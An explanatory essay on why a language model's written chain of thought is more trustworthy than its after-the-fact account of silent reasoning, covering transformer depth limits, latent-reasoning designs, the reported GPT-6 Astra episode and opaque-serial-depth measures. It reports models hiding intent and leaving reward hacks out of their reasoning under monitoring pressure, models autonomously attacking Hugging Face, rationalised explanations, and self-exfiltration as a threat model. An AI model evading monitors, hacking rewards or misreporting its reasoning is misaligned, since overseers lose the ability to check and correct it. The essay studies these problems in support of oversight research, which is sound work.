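# Why reasoning a model must write down is more trustworthy than its account of silent reasoning

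## Written reasoning, silent reasoning and reports

Written reasoning, also known as chain of thought, is text that a language model generates before its answer and reads back while producing the rest. A model can also reason silently, in the vectors of numbers from which it computes its next word, and show only the answer. If someone then asks how it reached that answer, it will produce an explanation, usually a fluent one, that can look identical to written reasoning. AI safety researchers often argue that written reasoning deserves more trust, because a model that needs it to reach the answer cannot write just anything there, while nothing in the computation constrains a later explanation. Whether they are right depends largely on how the model works internally.

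### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network introduced in 2017. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the vector and passes it to the next. These intermediate vectors are called hidden states. The model uses the final hidden state to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling step picks one. A single run from input to next token is called a forward pass. The new token is added to the end of the text, and the next forward pass starts again from the first layer.

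Layers do not work on each token in isolation. An operation called attention lets a layer draw on hidden states from earlier tokens, which the model keeps in a store so that it need not compute them twice. There is a restriction, though, and most of the argument about written reasoning hangs on it. As Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write it, layer $\ell$ working on token $t$ can reach only the earlier states in the set

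$$\{(t',\ell') : t' < t,\ \ell' < \ell\},$$

that is, states from earlier tokens *and* lower layers. Information moves forward along the text and upward through the stack. It never moves down.

Suppose a model has 40 layers, and a useful intermediate result, such as the carry in a long addition, first appears at layer 30 while the model is processing the tenth token. At the eleventh token, only layers 31 to 40 can read that result. The same is true at the thousandth token, so at most ten more layers of processing can ever build on it. Wang and colleagues call such information "depth-frozen". Later tokens cannot read the output of layer 40 at all, because the model does not store it. The lower layers can use a result only if the model samples a token that expresses it. That token enters at layer 1 of the next forward pass, so all 40 layers can work on it.

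So any long enough chain of steps, each depending on the one before, must pass through generated text somewhere. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, describes this text as the model's working memory for tasks that need such chains.

The text a model writes can carry only a little information from one step to the next. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) puts the capacity of one token at about 15 bits, enough to choose among some 33,000 possibilities. A hidden state of 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 40,960 bits, roughly 2,700 times as much, though a model may use only a small part of that capacity. The gap explains why engineers keep trying to pass information between steps without turning it into text. A model that has to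 pass its state through single tokens must either use many tokens to write that state out or compute parts of it again.

Reasoning models write the most before answering. Their developers train them by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and training strengthens whatever led to a reward. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the resulting model can produce a long chain of thought before it responds, trying different strategies and catching its own mistakes. The user may never see this text. OpenAI hid the chain of thought when it shipped its first reasoning model, o1-preview, and Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the main reason was to protect the text from pressure to supervise it. The text counts as written reasoning even when it is hidden from the user, as long as it consists of tokens that the model reads back.

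### Three ways to reason silently for longer

All transformers reason silently to some extent, because nothing that happens within a forward pass is written out as text. Models differ in how long they can reason this way. The usual measure is opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can run without passing through a readable step. For an ordinary transformer, this is roughly the number of layers, however much text the model writes. Several designs increase it, in quite different ways.

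The most direct is to skip the token. Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta published in 2024, takes the last hidden state and feeds it straight back into the first layer as the next input. In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, an ordinary model computes

$$y_{t+1} = \mathrm{Decode}(\mathrm{Transform}(x_t, S_t)),$$

where $x_t$ is the current state, $S_t$ the store of earlier states and $y_{t+1}$ a token. Latent methods of this kind drop the decoding and compute $z_{t+1} = \mathrm{Transform}(z_t, S_t)$, where each $z$ is a vector with no word attached to it. The model can do this many times in a row before it returns to text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, a proposal for how companies could measure this quantity, points to a further difference, in training. Picking a token is an abrupt choice, and the training signal that adjusts the network's weights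 cannot flow backwards through it. It can flow backwards through a chain of hidden states. Training therefore shapes each state directly for its usefulness to the next one, and there is no particular reason for the result to resemble anything a person could read.

Looped transformers, also called recurrent-depth models, still produce tokens but do more computation before each one. They run the same group of layers several times, each time on the output of the previous round. The idea dates back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. The best-known recent example is Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues built in 2025. Huginn has two opening layers, a block of four layers that repeats, and two closing layers. On every round, the repeating block receives the output of the opening layers alongside its own previous result. The number of rounds varied at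 random during training so that whoever runs the model can choose how many to use. Looping takes about as much computation as the same number of separate layers would, but the model has fewer weights to store.

After its rounds, a looped transformer emits an ordinary token, reads it back and continues, and a string of those tokens can be a chain of thought like any other. The rounds lengthen the silent computation between tokens, but each stretch still ends with a written token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* explains that no hidden state passes from one token to the next beyond what attention already allows. Some press coverage of Astra missed that the model can still reason in writing. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, wrongly states that the final answer is such a model's only output in natural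 language.

The full-bandwidth transformer, which Wang and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere published in August 2026, keeps the token and adds a second channel beside it. At each step the model fuses the newly sampled token with the top hidden state of the previous step, and the fused vector becomes the next input:

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t).$$

$h_{t-1}$ is the old hidden state, $e_t$ is the vector for the new token, and $W^H$ and $W^G$ are learned matrices. The function $\sigma$ maps numbers into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. So the hidden state supplies the content, and the token only scales parts of it. The extra arithmetic is less than 1% of a forward pass.

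Training such a model is harder than running it. An ordinary transformer learns from all positions in a text at once, which is impossible if each position has to wait for the state of the one before. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues run a text through the network, shift the top states one place to the right, fuse them with the tokens and run the whole text again. When they trained a model with only one or two such passes, the feedback became unstable once they extended it further than in training. Giving 3% of the training batches a third pass kept it stable. Their 1-billion-parameter models matched or approached ordinary ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text. They also tended to write shorter reasoning, but this effect disappeared after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests.

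The total chain of computation has a depth of order $TL$ for $T$ tokens and $L$ layers, with or without latent feedback. An ordinary transformer reaches that depth only by passing information through its tokens. In the paper's full-bandwidth model, a parallel path of the same length bypasses them. Redwood Research therefore counts all of that depth as opaque, even though the model prints text throughout. A reader who saw only the output could not tell the two models apart.

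Looping is the mildest of these changes in one respect, because its silent chain ends at every token and gets longer only if the developer adds rounds. With Coconut or the full-bandwidth transformer, the chain can keep growing for as long as the model keeps running.

### The Astra episode

Until September 2026, these designs were mostly research prototypes. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a leading commercial model, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026) reported that the model used one of them, a looping architecture, and linked the security risks to it. The claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development, according to Hashim (2026) in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* ("neuralese" is informal for reasoning that people cannot read).

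The news drew immediate concern. Hashim reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if true it might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, said the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that when several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative in July, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct what had happened.

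Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the paper by Korbak and colleagues, replied within hours. He said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", the company's 2023 model. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and the reply reads most naturally as a claim that OpenAI uses it sparingly. The Information had mentioned in its article that OpenAI was limiting the technique to keep the reasoning legible.

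This reply answers the fear that Astra thinks at length in silence fairly well, provided the figure is right. Silent reasoning depends on how many layers the model applies between tokens, and it makes little difference whether those are 64 different layers or 32 layers run twice. But OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders know the ratio but not the number of layers. The reply also covers only Astra as OpenAI now runs it. Greenblatt pointed out that it would be equally true of a model whose depth OpenAI has set low and could raise at will. An ordinary transformer doesn't allow this, because its depth is fixed when training begins. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, objected that other companies might go further even if OpenAI does not.

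Astra's written reasoning did become less useful to people monitoring it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, acknowledges that monitorability fell relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. The cause is disputed. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies that a new technique made the model's thinking less transparent, and says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that no one intended this. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* reports that Tomek Korbak, now at OpenAI, attributed the decline to more intelligent models and not to changes in architecture.

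Pachocki gave a longer account three days after the release, listing three factors. First, reasoning now mixes with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text, makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning. He did not list architecture, but Redwood Research is less sure about leaving it out and considers the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

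Outsiders can't easily tell which of these accounts is right, because learning more in pretraining and having more layers per token would both let a model do more in a single forward pass and reduce its need to write. Pachocki has seen the internal results, but OpenAI has an obvious interest in the answer. The episode does show that a company can lose some of the benefit of written reasoning without adopting anything like Coconut.

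### Reports after the fact

An after-the-fact report is a model's description of how it reached an answer, written once the answer is fixed. Suppose a bank asks a model whether to approve a loan, and the model replies "no" as its first and only token. When the bank asks why, the model writes a paragraph about the applicant's income and existing debts. That paragraph may be accurate, but the model wrote it after answering, so the answer did not depend on it.

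Hidden states from the pass that produced "no" are still in the model's store when it writes its report, and it can use attention to read them, subject to the same rule that information only moves up. A truthful report is therefore mechanically possible. It is equally possible for the model to ignore those states and base the report on what people generally write about refused loans in its training text. The answer would be the same in both cases, because the model gave it before writing the report.

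Text can come before an answer without influencing it. A model's first forward pass can settle the answer as "no" before the model writes three paragraphs of apparent deliberation and announces it. Those paragraphs are rationalisation, text that justifies an answer already settled without it. Conversely, an explanation written after an answer can influence later ones. If the bank then asks what the applicant should change, the explanation is part of the model's input and may well affect its advice. Text is load-bearing for a particular answer if removing or altering the text would change that answer, because the computation uses it. The same paragraph about income can be load-bearing for the advice even if it had no effect on the refusal.

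Training also affects written reasoning and after-the-fact reports differently. Korbak and colleagues write that a reasoning model is rewarded for its final answer, and that training shapes the chain of thought only through its contribution to getting that answer right. They contrast this with older models that users prompted to think aloud, whose reasoning was under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of their output. A report is ordinary output too, so the same pressure should apply to it. People who rate explanations tend to see only the explanation, so they can reward it for being clear and plausible much more easily than for correctly describing what happened in the model's layers.

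A false step in written reasoning can lead a model to a wrong answer, at least if the model relies on that step, whereas a false report on silent reasoning can't change an answer the model has already given. The model therefore has more incentive to be accurate in its written reasoning, but this falls well short of guaranteeing that the reasoning is true or the report false. A model might compute correctly with text that misleads readers, or report honestly for reasons unrelated to the answer.

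## The argument from necessity, premise by premise

On hard tasks, defenders of written reasoning claim more than an incentive to be accurate. They claim that the model has to put some of its working into text, because it can't finish the task otherwise. Korbak and colleagues set this out in July 2025 under the name "externalized reasoning property". A transformer facing a sufficiently difficult task must use its chain of thought as working memory, they write, and by default people can understand that text. Split into steps, the argument runs:

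1. A model can carry out only so many dependent steps in silence.
2. Some tasks need more dependent steps than that.
3. So when a model solves one of those tasks, some of its intermediate results pass through the text it writes.
4. The text carries those results in its ordinary meaning.
5. So someone who reads the text learns something true about the computation.

Premises 1 to 3 give the necessity guarantee, which is that a model must write down some of its working when a task is too long for silent computation. Without premise 4, the guarantee would be of little use to a reader.

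### What each premise needs

Premise 1 is a claim about architecture. To make it exact, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, borrow a measure from complexity theory. They break a network's computation into elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path from one readable step to the next. Many different circuits can compute the same function, so they take the shallowest:

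$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\ \max_{P \text{ in } C}\ \mathrm{Length}(P).$$

Here $C$ ranges over the circuits of reasonable size that compute the network's function $f_\theta$, and $P$ over the paths through each circuit. The size limit rules out a table that lists the right output for every possible input. Finding the shallowest circuit is probably infeasible, but any such circuit gives an upper bound on the minimum depth.

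For the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, which has 27 billion parameters, the bound is $11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T$ operations, where $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations, and the bound for the longest text the model accepts is 11,662. These are operations on single numbers, so the number of steps a person would recognise as reasoning is presumably far smaller.

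The limit differs between models and is rising. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve what models can do without written reasoning. Two months earlier, Pachocki, a co-author, had left architecture off his list of reasons for Astra's decline. The next section, on how much reasoning a model can do without writing, tests premises 1 and 2 together.

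Tasks with long unavoidable chains exist, at least if some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory hold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in an environment where actions have partly random results. An ordinary computer can find the best plan in a reasonable number of steps, but under those conjectures no shallow circuit can. Theory doesn't settle whether the tasks that worry people are of this kind. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, but they think many of them probably do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control.

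Models also write out a lot of reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud. It helps people who monitor models, but a model that doesn't need to write might stop. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk based on the paper, Korbak complains that critics rely too heavily on such cases. He argues that if researchers look for misleading reasoning on tasks that don't require written reasoning, they will find text that is only a performance. That seems a fair complaint about the older experiments, though it also limits his claim to tasks that do require it.

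Premise 3 follows from premises 1 and 2 if the model has nowhere else to keep its intermediate results. A model could keep them in a memory of unreadable vectors that persisted between runs, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that such a memory would make opaque serial depth unbounded.

There is also direct evidence that models use what they write. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, trained a small model to do long multiplication. Without written steps, it began to struggle when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger ones; with them, it was nearly perfect. They then altered single values in the written steps. When they changed a carry from 2 to 4 in the product of 8493 and 7, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the false carry implied.

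But some written values had no effect on the result. In a step that multiplied 7967 by 1, changing a carry from 0 to 9 did not change the partial product. The model had apparently learned to copy any number multiplied by 1. So a model can need its written working as a whole and still ignore parts of it.

Premises 1 to 3 would also hold for a model that wrote in a private code, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge. They expect models to use words as people do because pretraining on human text makes this a strong habit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues need the same assumption, since someone has to decide which steps count as readable before anyone can measure the distance between them. They suggest deciding by checking whether a person can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step alone, or by considering what training optimised the step to do. Premise 4 is covered in a separate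 section on whether text the model needs must be readable.

Even if all of this holds, under premise 5 the reader gets only "something true". Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some reasoning must appear in the text but other relevant reasoning may not, so a model could write out harmless-looking steps on a hard task and leave out the incriminating ones. Experiments have now shown such omissions, at least with harmless subject matter. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found that models could need their text to reach a medical diagnosis and still leave out a factor that influenced it. The move from premise 4 to premise 5 is tested in the section on text needed for the answer versus text needed for what the reader wants to know.

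### Two causal structures

The five premises concern written reasoning only. The comparison in trustworthiness also needs a claim about after-the-fact reports, namely that nothing similar ties them to the computation. Later sections examine that claim in people and then in models. The difference is easiest to see as a pair of diagrams, in which an arrow means that changing one thing can change the next:

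```
Written reasoning:    input ---> text ---> answer

Silent reasoning:     input ---> hidden state ---> answer
                                      |
                                      +----------> report
```

In the upper diagram, deleting or falsifying the text can change the answer. In the lower one, the report may draw on the same hidden state as the answer, but no arrow runs from the report to the answer, so deleting the report or filling it with nonsense leaves the answer unchanged. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, conclude that there is no strong reason to expect such text to be faithful, meaning an accurate account of how the model reached its answer, though they add that it could be.

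*ExplaGraphs* (2021), a project on explaining arguments, included an extreme case of the side branch. One network judged whether an argument supported or opposed a belief. A second network then received the belief, the argument and the verdict, and produced a graph of reasons. It had no access to the first network's hidden states, so it could not have been describing them. Its explanations nonetheless had the same format as those from systems that explained first and judged afterwards. A language model that reports on itself is better placed, because it can still read some of its earlier states, but a reader of the report can't tell whether it did.

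Putting the text before the answer does not guarantee that the upper diagram applies, and reading transcripts won't reveal which diagram does. *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) explains that different causal structures can produce identical observations and differ only when someone intervenes. Lanham and colleagues intervened by cutting a model's reasoning short after each sentence and asking for an answer immediately. The reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, so most of the text on the science questions was probably rationalisation.

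In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 on arithmetic and found both structures. In one condition they replaced the model's written steps with random ones. In another they kept the steps and added a wrong suggestion to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a false number.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Multiplication | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| With its own steps | 81.6% | 99.8% |
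| With random steps | 4.0% | 99.4% |
| With a wrong suggestion in the question | 84.8% | 82.6% |

For multiplication, GPT-4 wrote out steps before its answer, and the answer depended on those steps and hardly at all on the suggestion. It also wrote out steps first for addition, but there the answer depended on the suggestion and hardly at all on the steps.

An experiment like this can show that a model uses its written steps, but not that it needs them. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, got 99.6% of the additions right with its own steps and 27.8% with random ones. GPT-4 could do the addition with useless steps in front of it, so R1 could probably do it silently too, but it followed the bad steps anyway. The necessity guarantee requires a task that the model would fail without writing, and swapping in false steps can't show that a task meets this condition. Fu and colleagues also point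 out that real models mix the two structures to some degree, since every token can depend on everything before it.

### Five balls under five cups

A game shows how useful the guarantee is when it holds. Each of five cups hides one ball, and the balls are red, blue, green, yellow and white. Someone then swaps two cups at a time, 1,000 times. A model receives the starting arrangement and the full list of swaps, and must say where each ball ends up. We assume it can follow at most five swaps without writing anything down.

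That limit is an assumption, since a real model might shorten the task by regrouping the swaps. The game is standard in this field. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that following five or more objects through a series of reshuffles is complete for the complexity class NC¹, meaning that any other problem in the class can be converted into it. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves the same for videos of a shell game with at least five cups.

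Writing down intermediate steps can help even on a small task. *Statler* (2023) tested GPT-3 on a game with three cups and one ball. GPT-3 did much better when it wrote down the state after every swap than when it read all the swaps and then answered, and the gap widened as the number of swaps grew.

In the five-ball game, the stipulated limit forces the model to write an arrangement at least every five swaps. If it writes only that often, it produces 199 arrangements before the final answer. Suppose that at swap 400 it mistakenly writes red and green in each other's places, then follows every later swap correctly. A swap moves two cups regardless of what is under them, so red and green remain exchanged in every later arrangement, and the final answer has exactly those two balls in the wrong places.

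The same holds for any slip. Let $s$ be the true arrangement at swap 400, $s'$ the one the model wrote, and $g$ the combined effect of the remaining 600 swaps. Then

$$s' \neq s \quad\Longrightarrow\quad g(s') \neq g(s),$$

because swaps are reversible. If both arrangements led to the same final one, running the 600 swaps backwards from there would have to lead to two different places.

So if the final answer is right, the written arrangements were right too, unless one error cancelled another. Five balls make ten pairs, so if each slip swaps a random pair, a second slip has a one in ten chance of undoing the first. A single right answer is therefore good evidence but not proof. A long run of right answers is much better evidence, because a model that slipped often would give a wrong answer in most of the games where it slipped.

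The check works this well only because the model has to place all five balls. Published tests often require less. In HandSwap, a task from *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2025), people exchange the objects they are holding, and the model has to say what one of them holds at the end. A mix-up between two other people's objects could go unnoticed. Most reasoning is also not reversible. A calculation that ends by multiplying by zero gives the right answer whatever went wrong before, and a bad argument can reach a true conclusion. A right answer on an ordinary task is therefore weaker evidence that the written steps are correct than it is here.

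Errors can also cancel systematically. A model could write "red" for green and "green" for red from its first arrangement onwards, then switch the names back in its final answer. It would win every game despite writing 199 false arrangements. The swaps in the game cannot rule this out, so the example depends on premise 4, as does the rest of the argument.

Korbak and colleagues' caveat about silent reasoning also applies here. Training might have left the model with a tendency to misplace the white ball whenever the player is called Anna. The model needs its 199 written arrangements to follow the game, but all of them could be correct and the tendency could affect only the last line. A careful reader would notice that the final answer doesn't follow from the last written arrangement, but would not learn why.

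A model that can follow all 1,000 swaps silently, perhaps one built like Coconut, could play the same game and answer correctly. Suppose someone then asks how it got there, and it lists the arrangement after every fifth swap. If the entry for swap 400 has red and green exchanged, the answer is still right, because the model answered before writing the list. The right answer is therefore not evidence that any line of the list is accurate.

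Checking the report directly doesn't help as much as one might hope. Suppose that all 199 arrangements are correct. The swaps are still in the prompt, so the model can work out the arrangements afresh as it writes the report. The silent computation may never have contained them. It may have followed the red ball from beginning to end, and each of the other balls separately, without ever putting together the whole arrangement at swap 400. The report would then be a perfect solution to the puzzle and a false account of how the model solved it. (Asking for arrangements at intervals during the game is a different proposal, which belongs with the question of whether a report could be made necessary.)

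The problem also arises outside puzzles. *Recon* (2026), a paper on predicting what users will do, observes that many lines of reasoning can fit one action. If someone orders orange juice, "I was feeling thirsty" and "I like orange juice" both fit, though only the second explains why they didn't order water. A model that knows the order and has to supply the reasoning can write either, and it has no reason, from the order alone, to prefer the true one.

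### What training rewards

Pachocki makes a related argument about training. He writes that if developers reward the outcome of a model's reasoning and do not supervise the reasoning, training gives the model no direct incentive to write a chain of thought that hides misaligned ideas or objectives. OpenAI has tried to train this way since its first reasoning models.

Some algebra shows how differently such training treats reasoning and reports. Suppose that for a question $x$ the model writes reasoning $z$, then an answer $y$, then a report $r$, and that only the answer earns a reward, $R(y)$. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the average push on the reasoning and the average push on the report are

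$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(r \mid x, z, y)\big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model writes a given text, and $\nabla$ gives the direction to move its weights to make that text more likely. The net push on the report is always zero. Once the answer is fixed, the reward is the same whichever report the model writes, and because the probabilities of all reports add up to one, the pushes towards some and away from others cancel out. The net push on the reasoning is also zero if the reasoning doesn't influence the answer. It can be nonzero only when some ways of reasoning lead to better answers than others.

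This concerns only direct pressure. The same weights produce the reasoning, the answer and the report, so training one can alter the others. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding answers for looking good could affect the reasoning this way. The report, though, is under no direct pressure until someone grades it, and then the grader's preferences shape it.

Written reasoning can also become less trustworthy if a model is graded on how that reasoning looks. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that when researchers penalised "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

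*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more recent figures from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. They come from a small training run, separate from any production model, that put pressure on the reasoning text. Reward hacks are cases where a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26% more common. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, so training in general is unlikely to explain the change.

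Leaving the reasoning alone puts premise 4 at risk. Rewarding only right answers doesn't push a model to hide what it is doing, but it doesn't keep the reasoning readable either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think the text is probably still quite readable because reasoning training has so far shaped it less than pretraining has, and that this could change if developers scale up reasoning training a lot. Pachocki's rule therefore relies on pretraining to keep the text readable.

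On Pachocki's account, the rule lets developers monitor only the capability that a model gains by reasoning in writing. He does not claim that a model will write down misaligned tendencies that don't use its chain of thought. If a model can already carry out a harmful plan silently, training on outcomes gives no reason to expect any trace of the plan in the text.

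## How much reasoning a model can do without writing

Whether a model could carry out a plan silently depends on the first two premises of the necessity argument, which are that a transformer can run only a limited number of dependent steps between one written token and the next, and that some tasks need more. Both are easy to accept in the abstract, but it is much harder to say what the limit is for a real model and which tasks exceed it.

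### Counting the depth of a network

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define opaque serial depth in terms of two kinds of elementary operation. One kind combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or keeping the larger. The other changes a single number, for example by replacing it with zero if it is negative (ReLU). Each operation has a depth of 1. Operations that don't depend on each other's results can run in parallel, so a batch of them adds only 1 to the depth. Adding up a list of $n$ numbers takes a depth of about $\log_2 n$, because a circuit can add them in pairs, then add the sums in pairs, and so on.

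Their worked example is a tiny network that takes in one number, passes it through two layers of four units each, and puts out one number. The longest path through it goes like this:

| Stage | Operations along the path | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | multiply the input by a weight (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second layer | multiply (1), add four products in pairs (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | multiply (1), add four products in pairs (2) | 3 |

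The depth is therefore 9. The network performs 47 operations in total, but its longest chain of dependent operations has nine. Limiting depth hardly limits the total number of operations. With 1,024 units in each layer instead of four, the network would perform about 2.1 million operations and have a depth of only 25.

For real language models the depths run into the thousands. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out upper bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, each at the longest text it accepts:

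| Model | Parameters | Upper bound on depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 1 billion | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 billion | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 11,662 |

The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. A mixture-of-experts design can add parameters with almost no extra depth, because each layer holds many alternative blocks and runs a few of them side by side for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues used an automatic calculator to estimate the depth of one such model with 91 billion parameters at 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. Part of the gap arises because the mixture-of-experts model has only 28 layers. The calculator overestimates depth; its Gemma figures are about 28% above the hand calculations.

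How fast the depth grows depends on where a hidden path can go. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $D$ the width of the hidden states, $T$ the number of tokens and $T_{\text{cot}}$ the number of silent thinking steps. Up to a constant factor, the depths are:

| Design | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | $(L + T)\log D$ |
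| Latent chain of thought | $L\,T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |

In a transformer, a path goes through the layers once and ends in a token. Recurrent networks, an older design, update a running state at every token, so a path can also run the length of the text. In a latent chain of thought like Coconut's, the path goes through all the layers again at every step. With 40 layers and 1,000 tokens or thinking steps, the longest paths have lengths of 40, 1,040 and 40,000 respectively, ignoring logarithmic factors.

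Redwood Research gives a closer estimate for a standard transformer of width $d$ reading $S$ tokens:

$$L\,\big(4\lceil \log_2 d\rceil + \lceil \log_2 S\rceil + 17\big).$$

For a 40-layer model of width 4,096 reading 131,072 tokens, the count is $40 \times (48 + 17 + 17) = 3{,}280$ operations. But 65 of the 82 operations in each layer come from the logarithms, which arise from adding up long lists of numbers. Even 40 is probably too high a count of reasoning steps, since one useful step may take several layers.

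### Which steps count as readable

All these figures depend on the tokens being readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave largely to judgement. Redwood Research wanted a company to be able to settle whether the tokens are readable before it trains a model. Its proposal, published in September 2026 and in a fuller version that November, sets conditions on how the tokens get their meaning.

For a point in a model's computation to count as readable, the model must have learned in pretraining to produce material there that people can understand, which includes code and images as well as prose. Virtually every token it can produce there must also have acquired its meaning in pretraining. This excludes Coconut, whose intermediate states are not tokens, and "abstract" chains of thought, in which developers give the model new tokens with no meaning in any human language. Finally, the developers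 must not have changed the model so that it treats the tokens as another kind of data. Otherwise, a company could translate hidden states into a long string of ordinary words, translate them back at the next step and call the result readable. As an extra precaution, Redwood Research adds that training must not pass its correction signal backwards through the token.

Ordinary reinforcement learning violates none of these conditions, even if it leaves the chain of thought so garbled that nobody can follow it. This is deliberate, because testing whether people can follow the text requires a finished model, while the Redwood measure needs only the design and the training plan. It measures how far a model can compute without passing through a token that started out meaning something. A low depth therefore can't establish premise 4, that the token still has that meaning.

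The rule fits some models poorly. Certain text diffusion models draft a whole passage at once and then revise it repeatedly. They count as shallow because every draft consists of ordinary tokens, although Redwood Research suspects that their reasoning will be harder to follow than text written from left to right. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high depth figure because of a long chain of operations that each take very little compute, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in its own definition. The measure still separates existing models from the most worrying designs. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds a depth of 17,000, and a latent model that took 1,000 silent steps would be 1,000 times as deep as one forward pass.

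### What shallow circuits cannot compute

A limit on depth matters only if some tasks need more of it. Complexity theorists study this by asking how deep a circuit must become as its input gets longer. Four classes of problem matter here:

- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve, however long the input, if each gate may take a majority vote over any number of wires.
- NC¹ allows gates with only two inputs but lets the depth grow with the logarithm of the input length.
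- NC allows the depth to grow as any fixed power of that logarithm. It stands for everything that parallel computers can do very fast.
- P contains whatever an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time, one step after another.

In all four, the size of the circuit or the running time may grow only polynomially. Each class contains the one before it:

$$\mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{NC}^1 \subseteq \mathrm{NC} \subseteq \mathrm{P}.$$

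William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering without written steps, can solve only problems in TC⁰. Their proof allows the precision of the model's arithmetic to grow slowly with the length of the text. In 2024 Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved that with $T$ steps of chain of thought, a transformer of fixed depth can solve any problem that a circuit with $T$ gates can solve. A polynomial number of written steps is therefore enough to solve any problem in P.

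The gain from writing is real only if the complexity classes TC⁰ and P differ, which theorists believe but haven't proved. Tracking five balls under five cups as they are swapped is complete for NC¹. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, every transformer has some number of swaps beyond which it can't always track the balls silently. If they are the same, the theorem doesn't limit silent tracking. The planning problem that Brown-Cohen and colleagues use as their example is complete for P, so it has no fast parallel solution only if NC and P differ.

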